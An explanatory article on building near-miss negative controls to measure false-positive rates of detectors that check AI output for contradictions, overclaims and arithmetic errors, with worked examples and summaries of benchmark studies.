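# Near-Miss Negative Controls for Detectors that Check AI Output: Contradictions, Hedges and Arithmetic

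## What is a near-miss negative control?

A near-miss negative control is a piece of text that has no defect but resembles one that does. Developers use these controls to test output-verification detectors ("detectors"), which are rules, classifiers or language models that read AI output and flag a defined defect. A detector that reacts to the appearance of a defect will raise a false alarm on these controls.

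A contradiction checker compares the statements in a text, usually two at a time, and flags pairs that cannot both be true. An arithmetic checker finds the figures, redoes the calculation and flags any stated result that doesn't match. An overclaim checker flags statements that are worded more confidently than the evidence supports.

*VERITAS* (Stoffl, Wiestler and Paetzold, 2026) uses a very simple overclaim checker. VERITAS is a group of AI agents that tests medical hypotheses on MRI scans and gives a verdict of yes, no or inconclusive. A separate rule turns the agents' statistics into an evidence label, and a yes verdict counts as an overclaim unless the label is "supported". Because the check only compares the verdict with the evidence, a true verdict can still be an overclaim. On the hardest hypotheses, some of the single-model systems tested for comparison reached up to 92% correct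 verdicts, but none of those systems produced a correct evidence label.

### A running example

Suppose that an AI system writes a four-sentence report on an invented company, Halden Tools, from the company's records. The records give 260 employees on 30 June 2025 and 240 on 31 December 2025. All twelve shops changed their layout in the summer, and each sold more in the next quarter than in the one before. No shop kept the old layout, so nothing in the records separates the effect of the layout from that of the season. Revenue was £3.14 million from tools and £1.44 million from repairs. The AI system writes:

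> Halden Tools had 240 employees on 31 December 2025. On 31 December 2025 it had 260 employees. The new layout raised sales in all twelve shops. Rounded to the nearest £0.1 million, revenue was £3.1 million from tools and £1.4 million from repairs, £4.8 million in all.

The first two sentences contradict each other. The third states a cause as fact, although the records cannot establish it. Rounding cannot explain the wrong total in the fourth, because two amounts that round to 3.1 and 1.4 add up to at most 4.6. A small edit fixes each defect and leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

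| Defect | Matched positive (defective) | Near-miss control (sound) | Easy benign control (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 240 employees on 31 December 2025; 260 employees on 31 December 2025 | 240 employees on 31 December 2025; 260 employees on 30 June 2025 | 240 employees on 31 December 2025; the company sells and repairs tools |
| Overclaim | The new layout raised sales in all twelve shops | The new layout may have raised sales in all twelve shops | The shops changed their layout in the summer |
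| Wrong sum | £3.1 million and £1.4 million, £4.8 million in all | £3.1 million and £1.4 million, £4.6 million in all | Revenue from repairs was £1.44 million |

The near-miss controls keep the surface cues, which are visible features that often accompany a defect but aren't defects themselves. The headcount control still gives two different numbers for one company. The layout control still links a cause to a result in every shop, but "may have" is a calibrated hedge, meaning it expresses as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants. In the revenue control, the printed parts add up to 4.5 but the printed total is 4.6, which is correct because the unrounded total is £4.58 million.

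An easy benign control carries none of these cues, so a detector can pass it without checking anything. A matched positive differs from its near-miss control only in containing the defect. Testers need both, because a detector that never flags anything would pass every near-miss control. They usually make many controls by one rule, such as changing the date attached to one of two figures. These controls form a control family, and testers report their results together.

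### The four outcomes of a test

Here, "positive" means the defect is present and "negative" means it is absent. A detector either flags an item or passes it, so each item has four possible outcomes. In an invented example, an arithmetic checker reads 200 sentences, 40 of which contain a wrong sum.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sum present | 36 true positives | 4 false negatives | 40 |
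| No wrong sum | 24 false positives | 136 true negatives | 160 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Recall is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, 24 of 160, or 15%. Precision is the share of flagged items that contain the defect, 36 of 60, or 60%. Prevalence is the share of all checked items that contain the defect, 40 of 200, or 20%.

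Readers easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are false. The same 24 false positives make up 15% of the sound sentences and 40% of the flags. A set of near-miss controls contains only sound items, so the false-positive rate is the only measure in this list that it can provide by itself. Recall and precision both require items with the defect, and precision also falls as the defect becomes rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

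### Papers that use the opposite convention

Much research on checking claims calls "supported" the positive class, which reverses the meaning of a false positive. In the benchmark for VERITAS, for example, Stoffl and colleagues sort 64 hypotheses by role. The 37 positive controls should come out as supported, and the 12 negative controls, many of which state a real effect backwards, should come out as refuted. Another 6 are underpowered, meaning the sample is too small to settle the matter, and 5 are untestable because the dataset lacks the necessary data. Of the last 4, 2 are nonsense and 2 are hypotheses for which no effect exists.

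One positive control states, with support from the evidence, that the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat is lower in patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease that enlarges the heart, than in healthy people. A negative control changes "lower" to "higher". If a system answers yes to this untrue claim, the benchmark counts a false positive. For a detector that flags unsupported claims, letting the same claim through is a false negative, because the claim is the defect it should catch.

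A reader can convert such a paper's results by swapping false positives with false negatives and true positives with true negatives. If the paper reports 90% recall on supported claims, the detector wrongly flags the other 10%, so its false-positive rate is 10%.

The swap works cleanly only when there are two possible verdicts. On the negative controls, the GPT-5.2 version of VERITAS gave the correct verdict in 58.9% of the runs that reached one, and Stoffl and colleagues attribute the shortfall to verdicts of "inconclusive" on reversed hypotheses. VERITAS caught the defect in those runs if "inconclusive" counts as a flag and missed it if it counts as a pass, so a reader has to decide how to count it before converting anything.

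A control's true label can also differ from the one its designer intended. Of the 37 positive controls in the benchmark, 4 have the ground-truth label "refuted", including the hypothesis that patients with a thickened heart muscle have a smaller left ventricle at the end of filling than healthy people. Stoffl and colleagues score every run against the computed label, so the mismatch doesn't distort their accuracy figures. But if a tester assumed all 37 were sound claims and used them as negatives, about 11% of the set would contain the defect. That share is the set's label contamination, and it makes a detector look worse than it is because some of its apparent false alarms are correct.

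### Where the idea comes from

The name goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. His program learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. After it had stored a description of one arch, a teacher showed it a similar structure whose two pillars touched, labeled as not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found that the pillars touched only in the second, and added a rule that the pillars of an arch must not touch.

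*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) summarizes the definition of a near miss as a training sample that closely resembles the target concept but differs from it in a few significant points. The fewer the differences, the clearer it is which one matters. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) uses the same blocks to compare the near miss with a "far miss", in which the pillars touch and the roof also has a different shape. The far miss is less useful for explaining what an arch is, because either change could be the reason it isn't one. When the target concept is "contradiction", the two headcounts with different dates are a near miss in Winston's sense, and the easy benign control is a very far miss.

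The term "negative control" comes from the laboratory. A biologist testing samples for a virus also tests plain water, where any signal must come from contamination or another fault in the procedure. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, argued that epidemiologists, who mostly observe people and cannot randomize them, should adopt this routine precaution too. A later guidance paper, *Negative controls and how to use them*, sets two conditions that carry over almost unchanged to detectors. The control must have no causal link with the variable under study, and the same hidden confounding must affect it. A near-miss control likewise lacks the defect but shares the cue that might mislead the detector. The paper also recommends naming the suspected source of bias in advance, which for a detector means naming the cue before the test.

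Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, put the laboratory control into the language of probability. They write T for "the target is really there" and C for "the result looks convincing". The evidence that a convincing result carries is the ratio

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T).

Genuine results nearly always look convincing, so the numerator tends to stay near 1 and the ratio depends mostly on the denominator, the share of spurious results that also look convincing. Their example, which uses assumed figures, is the reconstruction of images from brain activity. If 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic and 90% of spurious ones do too, the ratio is 1.06, and realism is almost no evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and 90% of genuine reconstructions pass but only 1% of spurious ones do, the ratio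 is 90.

For a detector, T becomes "the defect is present" and C becomes "the detector flags it". The top of the fraction is then recall and the bottom is the false-positive rate, which gives 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 for the arithmetic checker above. (Kamitani and Shirakawa themselves use "false positive" for a convincing result with no target behind it. That is unsound output that gets through, so their usage too needs converting.)

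The main practical requirement is that a negative control go through the detector's whole procedure, including any rule that selects among results. Testing only one component understates the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose a detector has a language model check each sentence three times and flags the sentence if any check finds a problem. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences and the checks err independently, the detector wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A tester who ran the controls through a single check would report 5%.

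Kamitani and Shirakawa concede that a clean control is sometimes impossible, because when the surface features follow from the target itself, removing the target changes them too. The headcount pair is a mild case. Changing the date removes the contradiction, but the change is also plainly visible, so the control keeps most of the cues but cannot keep them all.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to language processing to address accidental patterns in test data. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" often appeared in contradictions and almost never in pairs where one sentence followed from the other, so a model could score well by learning those words. Gardner and colleagues made small edits by hand to existing test items, keeping such patterns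 but usually changing the correct answer. For example, a true caption about two chow dogs face to face becomes false when "cats" replaces "chow dogs".

They did this for ten datasets, and models at the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests. They also proposed a strict score, contrast consistency, which gives a model credit only if it answers every item in a set of close variants correctly. A near-miss control and its matched positive form the smallest such set, and a detector is consistent on it if it passes the control and flags the positive.

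Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data because a model trained on similar items could learn a new shortcut from them. A near-miss control is likewise reserved for testing. It therefore differs from Winston's near miss, which was used for teaching, and from the "hard negative" of machine learning, a sound item that developers add to the training data because models tend to get it wrong. Developers often find hard negatives by collecting a particular model's mistakes, which ties the collection to that model's quirks, whereas Gardner and colleagues edited their sets without consulting a model. The headcount pair with two dates could serve as either a control or a hard negative. Once a detector has trained on it and others from the same family, a pass may mean only that the detector has learned that family's pattern. The tester then needs new controls, preferably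 built by a different rule, to measure the false-positive rate.

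## Why can a detector pass an easy benign set and still flag sound output?

A detector can pass an easy benign set because nothing in the set triggers it. Suppose a contradiction checker flags any two sentences that give different headcounts for the same company. It correctly flags the contradictory Halden Tools pair, but it also flags the sound pair, which gives headcounts for two different dates. It doesn't flag the easy benign pair, which contains only one headcount.

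A tester who used only matched positives and easy benign controls would measure 100% recall and a 0% false-positive rate for this checker. A better checker that also compared the dates would get the same scores.

### The weighted sum

The false-positive rate on a set of negatives depends on how many of them carry the cue. Write c for that share, a for the rate at which the detector flags negatives with the cue, and b for the rate at which it flags negatives without it. Then

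False-positive rate = a × c + b × (1 − c).

The headcount checker flags every negative with the cue (a = 1) and none without it (b = 0), so its false-positive rate equals c, the share of negatives with the cue. The rate is 0% on a set where no item has the cue and 100% on a set where every item does. Most real detectors fall in between. A detector with a = 0.4 and b = 0.01, for example, wrongly flags 1% of easy benign controls, which lack the cue, and 40% of near-miss controls, which have it.

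The same sum works for any number of control families. If family k makes up a share wₖ of the negatives and the detector wrongly flags a share fₖ of that family, then

False-positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. In the invented example below, one contradiction checker reads two sets of 1,000 sound pairs.

| Control family | Rate of false flags | Set A: controls | Set A: false flags | Set B: controls | Set B: false flags |
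|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benign | 0% | 960 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Headcounts for different dates | 30% | 20 | 6 | 400 | 120 |
| Headcounts for different departments | 50% | 20 | 10 | 400 | 200 |
| All | | 1,000 | 16 (1.6%) | 1,000 | 320 (32%) |

The detector is the same in both sets, and only the mix of control families differs. A family with a weight of zero doesn't affect the overall false-positive rate, however badly the detector handles it, so adding thousands of easy controls would only make a misleading 0% look more certain. If testers report the rate for each family, readers can apply their own weights, though finding weights that match real use requires separate evidence.

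### A measured example from company names

Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, measured this effect in programs that decide whether two companies belong to the same corporate family, where the surface cue is a similar name. The data come from United States federal contract records, in which each supplier names its ultimate parent company. The benchmark has 54,864 pairs, with three false pairs for every true one. A "positive" here is a real family link, not a defect, and a false positive is a pair of unrelated companies that the program links.

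Every false pair joins a subsidiary to the parent of a different family. Gupta chose some of these parents at random and others because they shared a distinctive word with the subsidiary. A third kind, "same block", contains pairs that a quick first filter would pass on to the matching program in practice. The table gives the false-positive rates of the five programs.

| Kind of false pair | Exact match | Shared words | Character sequence | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
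|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same block | 0.5% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Shared distinctive word | 1.0% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

TF-IDF compares the three-character sequences in two names and gives rare sequences more weight. MiniLM is a small neural network that turns each name into a list of numbers, which lets the program compare names by meaning as well as spelling. All five programs appear to make no errors on random pairs, but TF-IDF's error rate rises to 3.2% on pairs from the same block and 4.6% on pairs with a shared word.

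These results are consistent with the weighted sum. TF-IDF's overall precision of 89.6% and recall of 67.3% imply about 214 false links among the 8,229 false pairs in the test set, or 2.6%. The formula gives the same rate, the average of 0.0%, 3.2% and 4.6%, if the three kinds of pair are equally common. On a benchmark with only random pairs, the rate would have been about zero.

Testers may also fail to notice the cue that helps a detector. In an early version of the benchmark, Gupta built each false pair from two subsidiaries, while the true pairs matched a subsidiary with its parent. Parents are often holding companies that don't sell to the government, so the records contain no address for them. A model could therefore recognize most false pairs by checking whether both companies had an address. It reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 88 out of 100 on the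 hardest pairs without learning anything about ownership. Gupta removed the shortcut by giving the false pairs the same structure as the true ones.

### Similar effects in output checkers

The company benchmark tests name matching. An equally clean gradient across several grades of sound text is hard to find for detectors that check AI output. The closest parallel is *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025), which tested language models as detectors of hallucinations, meaning statements that the source or the facts do not support. The models wrongly flagged true statements significantly more often when they contained a negation. This was true of every type of model tested, in question answering, dialogue and summarization.

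*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports false-positive rates for two checks in an automatic detector of invented numbers in financial text. The first check, for overt hallucinations, had a rate of 13.0% when compared with the consensus of human labelers. In 6 of its 7 false positives, the model had copied a figure faithfully from the source but written it as a currency amount, such as "$X million", and that format triggered the detector. A test set without currency amounts would have missed these six errors. The second check, which looked for patterns of meaning, had a rate of 12.0%, and 8 of its 9 false positives involved faithful paraphrases.

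Developers can also create an easy benign set by accident when they test their own work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had AI agents write programs that check whether other agents have solved a task. In all 36 configurations, these programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Many false rejections came from requirements that the task did not contain. Some agents had tested their programs only on solutions that met those extra requirements, so the tests could not expose the problem.

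A detector with high recall can still flag sound output. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), test suites written by language models rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. A suite that rejects almost everything also catches almost every wrong program. Keeping only the suites that accepted a set of known correct solutions left fewer suites, but it cut false rejections to at most 5%, and the remaining suites still rejected 83–100% of wrong programs.

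### How easy negatives teach the wrong lesson

A detector can also learn a surface cue from its training data. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied this in fact verification, where a model reads a claim and some evidence and answers SUPPORT, REFUTE or NEI ("not enough information"). Their test procedure, NEI-CAP, records how the dataset's builders produced each NEI item and reports results separately for each production method. The main experiments use SciFact, a collection of expert-written scientific claims, and five families of NEI items.

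| Family | Evidence paired with the claim | Shortcut or trap |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed or empty "no evidence" marker | Format and length reveal the answer |
| Random irrelevant | Text on an unrelated subject | The change of topic reveals the answer |
| Position-biased | Inconclusive sentences from predictable places in a document | Sentence position reveals the answer |
| BM25 near-miss | Inconclusive text that shares many words with the claim | Shared words look like support |
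| Cited non-rationale | Inconclusive text from a paper cited for the claim | A relevant source looks sufficient |

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents in keyword search. NEI-CAP also has families where the inconclusive evidence comes from the same document as the decisive evidence, where the claim stays fixed while the evidence changes, and where a chain is missing one necessary fact.

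Each version of the SciFact test contains the same 76 SUPPORT, 40 REFUTE and 61 NEI items, and only the evidence for the NEI items changes. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a modest-sized language model, on one family at a time and tested it on all five. The table gives the F1 score for the NEI label, which is 1 when a model finds every NEI item and applies the label to nothing else.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random irrelevant | BM25 near-miss | Cited non-rationale |
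|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

After training on placeholders, the model scored perfectly on new placeholders but recognized no NEI items from the two harder families. Differences in the evidence may explain this. A placeholder averages two tokens (words or pieces of words), while the hard items that human annotators later confirmed average 217. Random irrelevant evidence is nearly as long, at 182 tokens, but shares little wording with the claim, so a model can learn to detect it by the change of subject.

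The collapse occurred across several models and repeated runs. Qiu and colleagues repeated the placeholder experiment with DeBERTa and two similar models, using five random starting points for each, and all 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on the harder families. Baseline models for FEVER and HoVer, two collections of Wikipedia claims, showed the same drop, although nobody checked the hard items in those collections by hand.

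### Checking the labels

Label contamination could also explain poor results on the harder families, so two annotators examined 250 candidates from the BM25 and cited families. They judged 223 to be true NEI items and 27, or 10.8%, to be contaminated. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on whether the item was valid for 94.8% of the candidates.

The number of mislabeled negatives depends on the detector. Of the 27 bad items, the evidence supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13. A contradiction detector should pass the 14 supported claims and flag the 13 refuted ones, so only those 13 are mislabeled for that detector. A perfect contradiction detector would therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of 5.2% (13 of 250) on the unchecked set.

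Label problems can account for nearly all of a detector's apparent false positives. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers that should rely on given passages. The researchers planted a false claim and counted a flag as a false positive if the answer had avoided that claim. Human reviewers checked 25 of these supposed false positives and confirmed none of them. Of the 25 answers, 22 contained a different factual error, 2 had the wrong label and 1 was unclear.

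### Results on the 54 checked cases

The annotators classed 195 of the 223 valid items in NEI-CAP as hard. Most of the other 28 were on unrelated topics. Qiu and colleagues then put all versions of each claim in either the training data or the test data, which left 54 hard items for testing. The table shows how often DeBERTa gave each answer. The correct answer is always NEI.

| Trained on | NEI (correct) | False SUPPORT | False REFUTE |
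|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 near-miss | 0.691 | 0.142 | 0.167 |
| Cited non-rationale | 0.679 | 0.074 | 0.247 |
| Random irrelevant | 0.216 | 0.574 | 0.210 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.870 | 0.130 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.093 |

The last column gives the false-positive rate for a detector that flags contradictions. The evidence does not contradict the claim, so REFUTE is a false alarm. False SUPPORT means the model accepted a claim that the evidence does not establish, but this does not count against a contradiction detector, which should pass these items anyway.

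Training DeBERTa on the hard families raised its correct NEI answers from zero (0 of 54 for placeholders, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%) to more than two thirds, but all of that gain came from fewer false SUPPORT answers. The false REFUTE rates after this training were 0.167 and 0.247, no better than the 0.130 and 0.093 of the models that never recognized insufficient evidence. On 54 items a gap of a few points may be chance, but the DeBERTa results show no sign that learning to recognize insufficient evidence reduced false contradictions. SciBERT's false REFUTE rate did fall, from 0.426 after training on placeholders to 0.092 after training on BM25 near-misses.

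Mixing families in training helped more. Accuracy on the 54 items was only 0.178 with a mixture of the three easy families, 0.770 with a mixture of the two hard families, and 0.915 with a balanced mixture of all five. Since every item receives one of three answers, the balanced model's false REFUTE rate is at most 0.085. Its NEI scores were still higher on the easy families (about 0.90) than on the hard ones (about 0.80). It had also trained on every family in the test, so the result does not show how it would handle a new one.

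Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, collapsed only after Qiu and colleagues trained it on placeholders. Without any training on the task, it recognized 96.3% of the 54 hard items, partly because it overused the NEI label (45.3% of its answers, when the right share was 34.5%). It recognized only 1.1% after training on placeholders alone. After balanced training, it recognized 85.6% and used NEI at about the right rate.

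A model can even get a perfect score by giving the same cautious answer everywhere. In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues paired each of 114 claims once with decisive evidence and once with insufficient evidence. SciBERT, trained on position-biased items, correctly answered "not enough information" for every claim when the evidence was insufficient, but was right on only 0.6% of the same claims when the evidence was decisive. A contradiction detector that behaved this way would raise no false alarms on near-miss controls, and only the matched positives would reveal the problem.

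### Wrong acceptance is a different error

*SIN-Bench* (2026) shows an even steeper drop from easy to near-miss items, but it measures missed defects. In its SIN-Verify task, a model reads a scientific paper, a question, an answer and a chain of evidence, then decides whether the evidence is enough to support the answer. *SIN-Bench* compared 24 items with clearly irrelevant evidence and 24 near misses, in which the answer was correct but the evidence was ambiguous or incomplete. The correct response to all 48 was to reject the evidence.

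Gemini-3-pro and GPT-5 rejected every easy item. Of the 24 near misses, Gemini-3-pro got 6 right (0.250) and GPT-5 got 5 right (0.208). Random guessing would get about half right, so the models had a strong tendency to accept evidence that looked relevant.

The defect in SIN-Verify is insufficient evidence, so the benchmark's "hard negatives" are positives in the detector terminology used above. Accepting them lowers recall but doesn't affect the false-positive rate. SIN-Verify therefore supports the general point that difficulty depends on how testers construct the items, but it cannot measure how often a model rejects sufficient evidence.

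Legal checking has produced similar gaps. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), the model glm-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that a court decision contradicted and 9.55% of the claims that were absent from it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that recall was 16 to 63 percentage points lower for hard citation errors than for easy ones. A prompt that directed the models to the cited page improved recall on the hard errors, but it also raised the false-positive rate by 1.0 to 24.7 points, because it made the models more likely to flag any citation. A fix for wrong acceptances can thus make over-flagging worse, so a test has to measure both.

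### Are the items too artificial?

Some near-miss controls resemble cases from real use, not just puzzles that testers invent, so a detector's failures on them can matter in practice. The currency amounts in the financial study came from ordinary model output, and Gupta's same-block pairs resemble what a company-matching program normally receives.

Software repairs also provide natural near-miss controls, because the repaired version of a program usually looks much like the flawed one. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) studied tools that look for broken access control, a flaw that lets users reach data or functions they should not. The coding agent Claude wrongly flagged 3 of 31 real repairs, while the agent Codex and the researchers' own tool, FLINT, each wrongly flagged 7.

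The same study also compared flaws hidden behind an ineffective permission check with flaws that had no such check. FLINT identified 18 of 32 flaws with a misleading check and 27 of 43 without one. Claude identified 12 and 22, and Codex identified 15 and 25. All three did somewhat worse with a misleading check, but the gaps of roughly 7 to 14 percentage points could be due to chance in samples of this size. Naturally occurring decoys may be less difficult than the ones testers design.

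The objection is strongest when the editing itself leaves traces. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) altered 12 true claims about computer code to make them false, and an automatic scorer rejected all 12. But 6 of the altered claims stated that the code was correct, and the scorer could have rejected those from their form without reading the code, so only the other 6 tested whether it could tell true from false.

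Human checking does not remove such traces. In NEI-CAP, the hard items whose evidence came from the same document were valid, but their evidence averaged only 24 tokens. A simple classifier using features such as length and word overlap could tell them from the BM25 and cited items with 99.7% accuracy. DeBERTa trained on placeholders recognized 89.8% of these short items but none of the 54 longer ones, plausibly because short evidence resembled a placeholder. A tester who used only the short items would have concluded that the model could tell when evidence was insufficient. Using several families of items, built by different rules, makes this mistake less likely.

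So artificial controls can show that a detector depends on a cue, even if the cue is rare in real output. They don't measure how often the resulting false alarms will occur, because that depends on the weights in the formula.

### Do the items favor some models?

A control set can also bias a comparison between detectors if the tester builds it from one detector's errors. Suppose that detectors A and B each wrongly flag 100 of the same 1,000 sound sentences, and that their errors are independent. On a control set made up of A's 100 errors, A will have a false-positive rate of 100% and B a rate of about 10%, although both have a rate of 10% on the full 1,000 sentences.

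The simplest remedy is to choose items by a rule that does not involve the detectors under test. Qiu and colleagues selected near-misses with a keyword search and human review, and Gupta selected pairs by shared words. A rule can still be harder on some methods than on others. Pairs that share a word can obviously mislead a program that counts shared words, but MiniLM, which does not count them, had the highest false-positive rate on those pairs, so the weakness was not limited to programs that work like the selection rule.

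Testers who want to select items by difficulty can use a panel of models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) gave several language models code containing invented errors and calculated a "fool rate", the share of models that judged the faulty code to be correct. For near-miss controls, the equivalent is the share of models that wrongly flag a sound item. The panel should exclude the detectors being compared. People still need to check the labels, because an item that most models flag may actually contain a defect.

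*SIN-Bench* did not keep its panel separate in this way. Its near misses were items on which a jury of three models did not agree that the evidence was good, and the jurors came from a pool that included Gemini-3-pro and GPT-5. Gemini-2.5-pro, which was not in the pool, had the best score on the near misses, 0.417. Qwen3-VL-8B, also outside the pool, scored 1.000 on the easy items and 0.044 on the near misses, so the low scores cannot be due only to testing jurors on items they had helped to select. But the selection could have affected the order of the models, so the scores are a poor basis for ranking them.

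## How is a near-miss control built, and how is its label checked?

A tester builds a near-miss control by taking a defective item and changing only the part that makes it defective. The steps for the Halden Tools headcounts are as follows.

1. State the defect as a condition that people can check. Here, the text must give two different values for the same quantity, in the same company, on the same date.
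2. List the surface cues: two different numbers, one company name and the repeated word "employees".
3. Write a positive that meets the condition, such as the two headcounts for 31 December 2025.
4. Make the smallest edit that removes the defect and keeps the cues. Changing the second date to 30 June 2025 is enough.
5. Match controls and positives in length, topic and style. If June appeared in every control and in no positive, a detector could pass the controls by recognizing the month, so the tester varies the dates.
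6. Ask people to label the item without showing them the detector's verdict or the intended label.
7. Keep the item away from all tuning, which includes writing the detector's prompt and choosing its threshold as well as training it. Items made from the same sentence or template stay together, because a detector tuned on one of them has nearly seen the others.

A vague condition in step 1 causes problems at every later step. For example, if it is unclear whether "employees" includes contractors, two careful people can label the same pair differently and both be right under their own readings.

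The edited text must also agree with the records. Changing the second date to 30 September would also remove the contradiction, but the records contain no headcount for that day. The pair would still be a fair control for a contradiction checker, but a checker for unsupported claims should flag it.

### Organizing controls by family

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) organized a whole test set for hate speech detectors this way. The items imitate posts by people, not AI output, but "hateful" is the positive class, so the results need no conversion.

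Röttger and colleagues drew up 59 candidate test types from earlier studies and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate. They asked the employees what moderation systems get wrong. One described people who are flagged for quoting a hateful remark to condemn it, and such quotations became a control family. The researchers left out humor because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

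The final HateCheck test has 29 types of item, 18 hateful and 11 sound. Each sound item differs as little as possible from a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" differs by one word from "I hate immigrants". The table converts HateCheck's accuracy figures for some of the sound types into false-positive rates. BERT-D and BERT-F are the same small language model trained on two different collections of tweets, and Perspective and SiftNinja were commercial products.

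| | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Abuse aimed at objects | 12.3% | 15.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Praise for a protected group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Negated hate | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |
| All 11 sound families | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 13.4% |
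| Recall on hateful items | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |

Perspective handled swearing almost perfectly but nearly always flagged negated hate, a difference that its overall rate of 51.8% doesn't show. SiftNinja had the lowest overall rate only because it flagged very little.

Even the score for a single family can be too coarse. In the family for slurs that a group has reclaimed, BERT-D passed every item with one of the five slurs and failed every item with any of three others. Röttger and colleagues also caution that a good score on a family shows only that a particular weakness is absent.

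The list of families doesn't always carry over to a new setting. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the scheme to ten languages but dropped the families for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied similar tests to a general language model.

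### Four sources of items

Testers can obtain candidate controls in four main ways, each with its own bias.

| Source | What it offers | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriting rules | Exact control over what changes | Repetitive wording, and one faulty rule spoils many items |
| Retrieval of similar text | Natural wording | Favors whatever the search measures, and leaves labels uncertain |
| A detector's past false positives | Cases that occurred in use | Counts against that detector, and depends on earlier judgments |
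| Rewriting by a language model | Varied wording at low cost | Carries the model's style and its mistakes |

HateCheck built most of its items by rule. Of the 3,901 original items, 3,495 came from 460 templates with a blank for a slur or the name of a group, which gave all seven groups equal coverage. Annotators failed to agree clearly on only 22 items, but Röttger and colleagues removed every item built from the same templates, 173 in all, because removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer items than others.

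A control set built by retrieval contains less of the tester's own wording. But nobody has edited the retrieved text to make sure it is sound, so people have to check the labels, as they did for NEI-CAP.

A collection of past false positives is biased against the detector that produced them, for the reason given in the previous section. Its labels also depend on whoever decided that those flags were wrong. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues used interviews to collect the kinds of post that moderation systems get wrong, then wrote new examples of each kind. The same approach could keep the realism of past false positives and remove much of the bias.

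When a language model writes the control, the main difficulty is getting it to change only one thing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Dual Optimal*, when they built training data on how chatbots should behave. For each question, language models wrote one good answer and several worse ones. Each worse answer was meant to fail on exactly one quality, such as empathy or trustworthiness, and preserve the others. The researchers picked one of three models at random at each stage to dilute any single model's style. They also checked that the good and bad answers overlapped in length, so that length wouldn't reveal which was which. Finally, a small model and then four graduate students reviewed the results. A tester can take the same precautions when building controls.

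### Generating near-miss defects

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to make false claims that look well supported. Their method, which they call corrupt-and-propagate, begins with a true claim and its source. The model builds a three-layer graph:

- five observations, each stated directly in the source
- three context statements, each combining at least two observations
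- three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements

The model then corrupts one context statement or interpretation, for example by widening its scope, and writes a new claim that reflects the change. It leaves the observations unchanged.

In the Halden Tools case, such a claim might be "Sales rose in all twelve shops after the layout changed, more than in the shops that kept the old layout." The records support the first half, but the second half is false because no shop kept the old layout. A checker that looks up only the sales increase will accept the whole sentence.

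All eight commercial models in the main test rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims, by 2.0 to 26.7 percentage points. This held for clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini-3.0-Flash to check every part of a claim, it rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones.

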